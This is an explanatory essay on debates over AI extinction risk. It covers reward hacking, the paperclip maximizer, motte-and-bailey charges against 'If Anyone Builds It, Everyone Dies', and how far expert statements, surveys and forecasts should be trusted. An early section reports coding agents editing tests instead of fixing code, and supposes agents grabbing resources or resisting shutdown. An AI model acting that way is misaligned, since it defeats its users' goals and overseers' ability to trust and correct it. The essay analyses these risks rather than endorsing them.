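Many of the older discussions imagined programmers writing a goal in code for a machine that couldn't yet understand what they meant. By the time the machine could see the mistake, it would already have the wrong goal and a reason to keep it. Telling it in plain English to do what they meant wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would first have to program it to understand that instruction and care about it.

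Language models learned to understand ordinary requests long before anyone could call them superintelligent. If you ask a chatbot how to make more paperclips, it will probably suggest a second shift or a better machine, and you won't need to tell it that the staff must not be killed. A disaster caused solely by an AI taking its instructions too literally now seems much less likely than it did in 2003. Developers also no longer have to write out all of human values by hand. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing already contains a fairly good account of those values, and developers can try to train it to act on that account.

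It is still unclear whether the training works. Helpful answers don't settle this because, as Soares noted, a model with strange drives could give them too. Language models have therefore made Bostrom's accident less plausible but have done much less to rule out Yudkowsky's.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom advised building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal, so that a friendly one would stay friendly. Language models aren't built this way. Nobody can inspect one and find a line that states its goal, and it may not have a single goal at all. That makes it less likely to defend one purpose above everything else, but it also means we can't use Bostrom's argument to conclude that a model that behaves well now will continue to do so.

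Current models sometimes engage in *reward hacking*, which is a little like the paperclip story but not the same phenomenon. It means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, as the Tetris program did when it paused the game. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents that write software have sometimes changed the tests instead of fixing the program. This closely resembles perverse instantiation, because the agent meets the stated target but defeats its purpose. It can also illustrate the reply to Pinker, since a model may be able to explain that its user wouldn't want it to cheat and then cheat anyway.

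However, these agents usually lack the unlimited ambition that makes the paperclip maximizer dangerous. An agent that has faked its test results normally stops there and doesn't take over more computers to improve them further. It may not even have a lasting goal of scoring well, because training could have given it only a habit of taking shortcuts. The resemblance would be much closer if an agent gathered resources far beyond what its task required, or resisted shutdown to protect its score.

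### Companies as paperclip maximizers

The novelist Charles Stross and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang have both argued that corporations are already paperclip maximizers. Chiang suggested in 2017 that technology executives who fear a machine with one ruthless goal are really describing their own companies. O'Reilly Media's *Maximizing paper clips* discusses Stross's view alongside a similar one from the publisher Tim O'Reilly. It adds that a hypothetical AI is more fun to think about, and less threatening, than the economic and environmental problems we already have.

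Stross and Chiang are mainly criticizing what companies do now, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky are asking what a superintelligence might do later. Even if Chiang is right about why executives find the paperclip story so gripping, a superintelligence could still be dangerous. Bostrom said in 2003 that corporations are not superintelligences, because they aren't unified enough to count as single minds and do many things worse than one person can.

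O'Reilly writes that if we deal with our present problems, we will "inevitably develop the tools" for dealing with the ones AI poses. Some tools, such as audits and liability laws, should carry over. But fines and lawsuits restrain a company because it can't overpower the courts, and they would restrain an AI only as long as it couldn't either.

The comparison with corporations is more useful as an answer to Pinker. He assumes that engineers will make a powerful machine safe before anyone relies on it, as they do with bridges. If Chiang is right that companies pursue growth with little regard for the damage it causes, some may not give their engineers enough time to make the machine safe.

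## The charge of motte and bailey

Critics suspect some people who warn about AI of a dishonest retreat. They suspect these people of announcing that superintelligence will kill everyone, defending only the claim that there is some risk worth attention, and then using the support they win for policies that make sense only if everyone is going to die. Someone who warns that an AI will turn the planet into paperclips can fairly reply, when challenged, that paperclips were only an example.

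The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this maneuver after a medieval castle in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). The motte is a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but dark and damp. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch. People live in the bailey, run to the motte when attackers press hard, and come back out when the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is the exciting claim someone wants to make but can't easily defend, and the motte is the dull claim they can defend easily.

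Shackel later gave an example on the Practical Ethics blog. "Morality is socially constructed" sounds like a radical claim about right and wrong. When challenged, the speaker explains that "morality" meant only our *beliefs* about right and wrong, which obviously come partly from other people. This speaker equivocates, but Shackel points out that people can also retreat without using a word in two senses, by making a weaker claim in different words.

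Strictly speaking, Shackel says, a motte and bailey is a doctrine, or set of claims, that makes certain fallacies easy to commit. Many people call the doctrine itself a fallacy. The crudest of the fallacies is to offer reasons for the motte as if they supported the bailey, as in "Many experts think AI could be disastrous, so it will be."

Honest argument can look like a motte and bailey in three cases. First, people who give up a bold claim under criticism, and don't go back to it, have changed their minds. Second, a teacher may give a simple version first and add the exceptions later, which is fine if students don't have to press for the exceptions and the teacher's conclusions allow for them. Third, different people in a movement can believe different things. Shackel accepts this last excuse only in part. People don't commit a fallacy just because someone else said something different,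 but when they declare their support for the same doctrine, we can criticize those who push its bold part while their colleagues defend the modest part.

"AI safety" isn't a doctrine in this sense, because people work on it whether they think the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent or 99 percent. To support the charge, a critic has to show that the same speaker, or a group committed to the same claims, made the bold claim, retreated to the modest one when challenged, and later returned to the bold one without answering the challenge.

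### The title and the sentence behind it

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the obvious test case because its title makes such a bold claim. The book's more careful one-sentence thesis is that if someone builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." The title leaves out the conditions about techniques and understanding, and shortens "artificial superintelligence" to "it".

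Because of the conditions, someone who expects researchers to understand AI far better before anyone builds a superintelligence could reject the title and accept the sentence. Raemon, in *The title is reasonable* (2025), defends the book partly on these grounds. Raemon takes "it" to mean an AI smart enough to be confident of defeating humanity, notes that the book makes no confident claim that such AI will come soon, and calls the thesis relatively narrow.

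The thesis is so narrow that it could serve as a motte, because anyone would be alarmed by an AI that can defeat all of humanity and whose makers can't predict what it will do. But the case for the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want also depends on the claim that companies may build such an AI before their understanding catches up. The thesis's conditions are vague too. Raemon concedes that the book is slightly unclear about "current techniques", so if a superintelligence turned out to be harmless, a defender could say that its makers hadn't used anything remotely like those techniques.

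Little suggests that the authors use the sentence this way. They print the conditions in the book's introduction, where readers will easily find them, and argue separately that companies are racing toward superintelligence. Yudkowsky made much the same claim in Time magazine in 2023. In a passage quoted in *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, he called everyone's death the "most likely result" of building superhuman AI in anything like current circumstances, and added that he didn't mean "maybe possibly". The title therefore looks more like a simple version of their claim, which the authors then qualify.

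They do retreat slightly in their online answers, which Raemon quotes, by denying that the title expresses complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. This weakens "everyone dies" to "everyone almost certainly dies", which is still a much stronger claim than "there is some risk worth attention". But the comparison assumes too much to defend the title, because the friend already knows that poison kills people, while the book's readers want to know whether superintelligence is like poison at all.

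Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, restores the missing conditions and would add "probably" before "dies". *Would it have been better to use a title* considers "If anyone builds it, everyone loses", which would have been easier to defend and which more of the authors' allies might have supported. But if Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen that title and still argued in the book that everyone would die, they would have been more open to the charge of motte and bailey.

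### Evidence that could count against the thesis

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of avoiding any test of their book's argument. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their essay begins by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. The book's chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals includes about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but almost no research on real models. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for evidence from an existing superintelligence.

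They also reject Soares's argument that friendly behavior is little evidence of a model's real motives. By the same reasoning, they say, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is weak. We trust the coworker because we have long experience of coworkers, who hardly ever poison people. We have no such experience of superintelligence, and the coworker, unlike the model, wasn't produced by rewarding friendly behavior thousands of times.

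Their complaint does hold against one part of the book's case. Soares counts chatbots' failures as evidence of strange drives, but doesn't count their helpfulness as evidence against them. If failures make the theory more likely, a lack of failures in the same situations must make it less likely. Suppose a reader thinks strange drives and decent drives are equally likely explanations of a model's behavior, and that the chance of seeing odd failures is 90 percent under the first and 60 percent under the second. Seeing failures raises the probability of strange drives from 50 to 60 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.5), and seeing none lowers it to 20 percent (0.1 ÷ 0.5). Evidence can therefore count against the theory, and its defenders should say how good a record would change their minds. Barnett and colleagues think the failures don't support the theory anyway, because cheating and flattery are human vices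 rather than alien ones.

Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares respond to awkward evidence by insisting that their theories were always compatible with it. Either the two are reinterpreting their old claims, or the claims were always too vague to test. Only reinterpretation would be a motte and bailey. To show it, a critic would have to compare an old prediction with how Yudkowsky and Soares later interpreted it, which Barnett and colleagues don't do. In a related dispute about whether a superintelligence would misunderstand human values, Yudkowsky denies ever making the claim that critics attribute to him.

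The essay also argues that the thesis is wrong. Evolution could shape our motives only through genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts all of a model's connections directly. Barnett and colleagues also share Kraus's hope of gradual progress, with a long middle stage in which AI systems are hard to shut down but can't take over the world, much like Microsoft. These are good reasons to doubt that doom is nearly certain, but weaker reasons to think the risk is tiny. Developers would still have to know what to reward in training, and the middle stage would help only if they noticed problems and had time to fix them.

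### Serious risk without near-certainty

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose five-stage estimate came to 2.6 percent, also reviewed the book critically but thinks the danger is serious. He wants the world to do much more about it and encourages readers to work on alignment. He objects to the book's near-certainty, arguing that a story about an AI takeover can show that one is possible but not that it will happen. He also thinks near-certainty leads to bad strategy, because if only a ban can save us, all other safety work looks futile.

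Max Harms of MIRI replies that the book argues that everyone will die, not that its readers should be more than 90 percent sure of it. Harms thinks that a short book for the public couldn't justify that much confidence, and that the authors' own confidence comes from years of looking for solutions without finding any. Harms also says that weak evidence for a claim isn't a reason to think it's false.

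That is usually true, but if the book's arguments show only that extinction is worryingly plausible, they support the motte while the title asserts the bailey. As an easy remedy, one reader suggested warning people in the introduction that a short book couldn't explain why its authors were almost certain. Readers who finished it thinking only that AI *might* kill everyone would then know that they hadn't missed anything.

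Harms comes closer to a real motte and bailey on another point. The book is mostly about an AI that kills us in pursuit of its own strange goals, but Harms says the title would also be true if people used a superintelligence to make a biological weapon that killed everyone. Harms raises the charge of motte and bailey against this reply, admits it is close to one, and answers that both dangers support a ban. That seems a reasonable argument for the ban, but such an attack wouldn't confirm what the book says about AI's goals.

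A similar dispute followed a critical review by the philosopher William MacAskill. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who argued that we can hardly be more than 90 percent confident that a race to superintelligence will go well. That leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that this isn't the book's argument. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agreed that much weaker claims are what matter for most decisions. But he thought the book's emphasis was on a stronger claim, so a reviewer could reasonably respond to that one. Bensinger said MIRI cared far more about agreement that the situation was crazy and that governments should get involved than about whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or even worse.

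This is the closest the dispute over the book comes to a full motte and bailey. MIRI's president co-wrote the bold claim, and his colleague Bensinger defended a weaker one under pressure. But Bensinger may have been offering a second argument for the same policy, for people who don't accept the first. That would be honest, and it would be a problem only if a 10 percent risk couldn't justify the policy.

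### Whether a ban needs near-certainty

In *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, Kendiukhov complains that critics conflate three claims: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that we should "shut it all down". Critics often find fault with the arguments and then reject the title and the policy too, without explaining why flaws in the arguments would make either wrong.

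Kendiukhov thinks the book's title would still be true if more than 95 percent of its specific arguments were wrong. One commenter replied that the title would be in serious doubt if even half of them failed. Who is right depends on whether the arguments describe separate routes to disaster or steps along a single route.

Kendiukhov says the probability of doom only has to be non-negligible to justify the policy, because the stakes are astronomical. People do take precautions without being certain of the danger, such as installing smoke alarms. But a worldwide ban is far more burdensome than a smoke alarm, and there are other precautions to choose from. MacAskill describes a view on which the risk of AI takeover is between 1 and 40 percent, and the best response is to do many things that each help a little. He says he doesn't know anyone who puts the risk at 10 percent and also thinks that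 only a global moratorium could reduce it.

Some invented numbers show how much the starting probability matters.

| Starting view | Risk with no new action | Risk with many smaller measures | Risk with a ban | Extra benefit of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom is nearly certain | 95% | 90% | 30% | 60 percentage points |
| Doom is a serious risk | 10% | 4% | 2% | 2 percentage points |

On the first view, the ban is worth almost any sacrifice. On the second, its benefit is still huge, since a 2 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. But the ban's side effects could outweigh that benefit. MacAskill worries, for example, that centralizing AI development could make it easier for a group to seize power. If that added three percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the smaller measures would be safer.

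So Kendiukhov is right that a ban doesn't strictly require near-certainty of doom. But anyone who argues for a ban from a modest risk has to show that the alternatives would reduce that risk much less. Someone who is nearly certain of doom has usually argued this already, because doom can be nearly certain only if the other precautions are likely to fail.

### The authors' reasons for speaking plainly

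Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the modest message on purpose. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, rejects the advice to talk about job losses, terrorists or the water that data centers use when what really worries you is extinction. He gives four reasons:

- People notice dishonesty, and arguments about a problem you consider secondary tend not to quite make sense.
- Hiding the concern is probably unnecessary, because officials are more open to it than people expect.
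- Measures against deepfakes or terrorism won't stop anyone from building superintelligence.
- There may not be time to introduce the idea gradually.

Soares supports the second by describing a dinner at which people who were worried about AI brought up AI-assisted terrorism. An elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping us out, possibly within three years.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares describes a modest message that backfired. SB 1047 was a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that it should have been even milder, while Soares concluded the opposite. JD Vance had said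 that AI regulation would entrench the existing technology companies, and Soares thought that politicians were mistaking a warning about extinction for an attempt to protect big business. He asks why someone who really believed everyone was going to die would propose annual reports.

Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both explanations. He thinks the praise for his own book is better evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. His friend found the endorsements surprising but pointed out that blunt talk might work in 2025 without having worked in 2023.

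Some of the endorsements support a weaker claim than the book's title. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended the book as an account of the risks that AI "could pose". Jack Shanahan, a retired general, wrote that he was skeptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction but wanted prudent precautions. Counting these two as support for the title or for a ban would be the misuse that critics complain about. Soares prints Shanahan's doubts and calls his statement qualified, so readers can see the difference. The praise does show that some serious people will listen to a blunt warning without accepting all of it.

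Others stop listening. MacAskill tried to persuade someone who took AI takeover seriously to start giving to AI safety. This person could have doubled charitable funding for the field, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's article in Time was largely responsible. This is a single anecdote, like the dinner, but it suggests that a bold message can also damage work that doesn't depend on it.

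### The same test for skeptics

Skeptics can make the same move in reverse. Their motte is the easily defended claim that catastrophe isn't certain, and their bailey is the claim that the danger isn't worth acting on. Arguing from the first to the second is the crude mistake Shackel describes. By the same reasoning, people would have no reason to buy smoke alarms, since a house fire isn't certain either.

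Several of the book's critics don't do this. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a risk of a few percent is appalling. Kraus's review for Lawfare calls the thesis unproven but also suggests ways to make a takeover harder. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, thinks AI is dangerous in roughly the way physics and biology are, though perhaps more so, and that we should reduce its risks by similar means. Gyges rejects a ban without rejecting all precautions, but goes too far in treating the case for a ban as refuted once near-certain doom is refuted, since someone might support a ban because of a smaller risk.

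Reason's review is a harder case. Its headline says that superintelligent AI "Is Not Coming To Kill You", a prediction as flat as the book's title. The reviewer calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. That is a sensible standard for the claim that everyone will die, but failing to meet it doesn't show that nobody will. The reviewer does give some positive reasons for confidence, such as the comparison with markets. The reviewer also says the authors believe that research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, although their title begins with "If" and they are campaigning to stop such machines from being built. The review overstates its case, but it isn't a motte and bailey, because it doesn't retreat to a weaker claim and then return to the stronger one.

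Barnett and colleagues mostly avoid a motte and bailey. They say that some risks from AI are plausible, especially those with precedents in current systems, such as flattering users and cheating on tasks. They also call it implausible, not just uncertain, that today's AI is secretly plotting against us, and they give reasons. But their essay ends by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares's ideas are a poor basis for public policy. Their arguments reasonably support that conclusion if they mean only a worldwide ban. To reject any policy aimed at preventing extinction, they would have to show that the risk is too small to matter, and most of the essay argues only that the book hasn't shown it to be overwhelming.

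## Expert concern offered in place of an argument

Barnett and colleagues complained that they were given parables instead of evidence. Many short cases contain neither and rely instead on the fact that experts are worried. Most of us can't check an AI researcher's reasoning any more than a heart surgeon's, so it is often sensible to rely on their word. How much we should do so depends on who is speaking and why.

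### When testimony is good evidence

Suppose a surgeon says a patient needs a heart operation. We have reason to believe this because the surgeon knows about hearts and we can look up how earlier patients fared. We should be more confident if another surgeon examines the patient without seeing the first one's notes and agrees, and less confident if the hospital pays its surgeons a bonus for each operation.

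Testimony is most useful when the speakers know the subject, have a record we can check, reached their views independently and don't gain from being believed. These conditions matter because they affect how much more likely the speakers are to make a claim if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose you think there is a 2 percent chance that AI is heading for catastrophe, and then an expert warns that it is. You believe that such experts warn 60 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the danger is real in 20, and the expert warns in 12 of those. It isn't real in the other 980, but the expert still warns in 196 of them. The danger is therefore real in 12 of the 208 worlds with a warning, so the warning raises your estimate from 2 percent to about 6 percent.

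The same calculation is quicker with odds:

*new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the warning is if the danger is real*

The odds start at 2 to 98, and the warning raises them to 6 to 98. If a second expert investigates independently and also warns, the odds rise to 18 to 98, a probability of about 15 percent. But if the second expert only repeats the first, the second warning adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 6 percent.

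Ten independent warnings of this strength would raise a probability of 2 percent to more than 99.9 percent. A letter signed by ten researchers should not make anyone that certain, because their opinions overlap heavily. Researchers read the same books, work in the same few companies and talk to each other.

An expert's silence is also evidence. In the example, an expert who looks into the danger has a 40 percent chance of not warning about it if it is real, and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. One warning and one such silence would together raise your estimate from 2 percent to only about 3 percent. A list of signatures doesn't show how many people read the statement and decided not to sign.

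### What people sign

Many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement know the subject well, since they helped create modern AI. Their signatures are weaker as independent evidence, because they all endorsed one sentence that one organization had written. Still, so many prominent signatures would be hard to explain if leading researchers thought the danger was absurd.

The statement gives no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both Yampolskiy and someone who put the chance at 1 percent could reasonably call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority.

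In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a more specific statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Signatures from outside the field show that the demand has wide appeal, but they aren't evidence about what AI will do. The statement also mentioned worries ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, so someone could have signed it without having extinction in mind.

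In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. It includes comments from some signatories, which show how much their reasons differ. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Dawn Song wrote about AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in software. Laura Weidinger wrote that *if* AI will be as transformational as electricity, we had better introduce it deliberately. All three could agree with the request while disagreeing about whether AI might take over.

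Adding up the signatures on these letters would also count some people several times. Hinton and Bengio signed both the 2023 and 2025 statements, and in October 2026 they joined more than 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signatories also wanted companies to make AI security breaches public, which is a good idea even if AI will never threaten our survival.

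### The 2023 survey of researchers

A survey can reach people who would never sign a warning. AI Impacts ran the best-known one in late 2023, when it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. People still cite it, but it is now mostly of historical interest because the researchers answered before AI agents could do much useful work.

The survey asked randomly chosen groups slightly different questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

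| Cause in the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 95 percent, the median is 5 percent but the mean is 14 percent. A writer can therefore make the same answers look more or less alarming by choosing whether to quote the mean or the median.

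The effect of the wording is more troubling. Losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy us, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet the median estimate was twice as high for the narrower question. Mentioning a particular route to disaster probably made it easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, many respondents can't have been reporting careful estimates they had worked out beforehand.

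Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, was one of about 20,000 people invited. He declined because many questions seemed to come from the perspective of people already worried about extinction, and some required respondents to assume that AI would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, complaining that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, and suspected that the people who answered were more junior or keener to be heard.

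Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most researchers saw extinction as a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Some critics suspected bias because AI Impacts had taken money from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that worries a great deal about AI. Grace pointed to her long article of counterarguments to the case for extinction, and said her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people thought.

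Grace is right that the question is worth asking. Dietterich's point about assumptions is fair for some of the questions, but respondents didn't have to assume that such AI would be built when answering those in the table. His doubt that most respondents were performing a careful risk analysis is harder to answer, and the effect of the wording supports it. Mitchell's worry about who answered also matters, since only about one in seven of those invited did, and nobody knows whether the rest were less worried. The survey is good evidence that concern isn't confined to a few eccentrics, but it does little to establish that the risk is 5 percent rather than 1 or 20.

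### Do the worried experts know more?

Field surveyed 111 people, most of them academics, to find out why experts disagree. They were about 10 percent of those emailed. Nearly four-fifths agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These answers are compatible, because a danger can be both real and exaggerated.

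In the most widely quoted result, the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Among those who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of everyone else.

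Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, many skeptics would worry more if they knew the arguments, and we should give more weight to the experts who know them. If someone has never heard the argument that a system has reason to avoid shutdown, their confidence in the off switch is weak evidence that it would work.

But worry could also come before knowledge, since people who already fear AI are more likely to read about AI safety, and people who find the subject silly are unlikely to learn its vocabulary. The people who know the most astrological terms probably believe in astrology more than average, but this doesn't show that astrology is true. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single fellowship program, and they presumably applied because they were worried. They were also slightly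 less familiar than the others with some ordinary machine learning concepts, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance.

Field's survey included an experiment that might have helped to decide between these readings. Participants read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a news article that didn't mention extinction. If skeptics were unworried only because they hadn't heard the arguments, the warnings should have changed some minds, but any changes were too small to distinguish from chance. This counts slightly against the first reading, but a passage that takes less than five minutes to read can't replace a real education in the subject, and only 87 people reached the final part.

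The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was weak (−0.23), so differences in one account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 the most quoted warnings came from people who build AI. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He said researchers carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

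Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Others soon joined in. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, was just joining its board and safety committee, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In October, Bengio asked the companies' researchers to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink (*If you prioritize safety,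 leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). He quoted Coxon on how colleagues seemed resigned to the race happening.

These warnings weren't timed independently, since Hubinger was answering Coxon and Bengio was quoting him. But people can prompt each other to speak without copying each other's opinions. Bengio writes that he began devoting himself to the risks of AI after ChatGPT came out, long before Coxon resigned. The rush of statements therefore shows less than it seemed to at the time, because most of the opinions behind it weren't new.

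It also helps to separate what these people saw from what they predict. Coxon is a good witness to how researchers at two companies talk and what pressure they are under. Hubinger is in an excellent position to know whether Anthropic has a plan. Neither has seen a superintelligence, so their estimates of the chance of extinction are forecasts like everyone else's, though made with better information about current models.

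Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Hubinger said it was his personal view, but people easily drop such qualifications when they repeat a number. Shendruk's own article changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which makes the claim much more alarming. Even Hinton, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable", said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

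### Skill at AI and skill at forecasting

Being good at machine learning doesn't make someone good at predicting what machine learning will do to the world. An engineer who designs excellent car engines may have no idea how many people will die on the roads in 2050. Forecasting is a separate skill, which superforecasters have demonstrated through unusually accurate records in forecasting contests, mostly on politics and world events.

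In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. If forecasting skill were all that mattered, we should trust the lower number.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. It happened in July 2025. People who did well on the short-term questions were no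 more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly, so we can't yet use their records to decide whose long-term estimates to believe.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate, with incentives to share the best arguments, left both sides roughly where they started. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later exchange among 22 people, in which the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 150 times the skeptics' 0.12 percent. A writer who chooses which experts to cite can therefore find support for almost any level of worry.

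The institute's 2026 panel is more useful because it regularly surveys the same large group of experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives their forecasts of when AI will outdo very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates concern only the first step of the long argument, that people will build very capable AI, and not whether it will kill anyone.

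They also come from a question about what other panelists will think. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute had to correct its report of an earlier question framed this way. The panel may also still be underestimating the pace of progress. It predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person three to four hours. Before the survey closed in May, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

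The panel's next survey, in May and June, did ask about a catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert puts the chance that AI causes one by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if progress by 2030 is rapid. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also from the institute, gives the experts' overall estimate as 2 percent by 2050, compared with 6 percent from a group of leading AI models.

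| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |
| AI models, 2026 | AI causes the death of at least 10% of people | 2050 | 6% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | More than 10% |

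Hubinger's estimate is at least five times the panel's, even though it is for a worse outcome in less time. Disagreement about the speed of progress can't explain the whole gap, because the panel's figure is only 5 percent even when the experts assume rapid progress. Hubinger and the panel must also disagree about how dangerous very capable AI would be, or how well people would respond. None of the estimates covers a permanent loss of control without mass deaths.

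### Who gains from being believed

Company leaders have an obvious reason to call their technology dangerous, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and such warnings can attract investors. Leaders may also hope for rules that hurt smaller rivals more than their own companies. When several chief executives began calling for a slowdown after Coxon's resignation, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* noted that China had called the idea a Cold War tactic.

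A motive of this kind weakens testimony but doesn't turn it into evidence for the opposite. Suppose a chief executive would warn us 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. The warning should then raise our estimate of the probability of danger from 2 percent to about 2.2 percent. We should mostly ignore such a warning, but it shouldn't make us feel safer. The same reasoning applies to leaders who say that AI is perfectly safe, since they profit if governments don't regulate them.

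The leaders' decision to keep building AI doesn't prove that they are insincere, either. If Coxon is right, many people in the industry believe in the danger and continue because they think someone worse would take their place. Bengio is less forgiving and writes that the chief executives don't act like people who believe they have a choice.

Warnings deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's own interests. Coxon gave up a career in the industry, and Hubinger publicly admitted that his employer had no plan for its most important problem. Hinton left Google in 2023, citing his age but also warning about the technology. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to so he could keep doing work he loved, which is a good reason to take his change of mind seriously.

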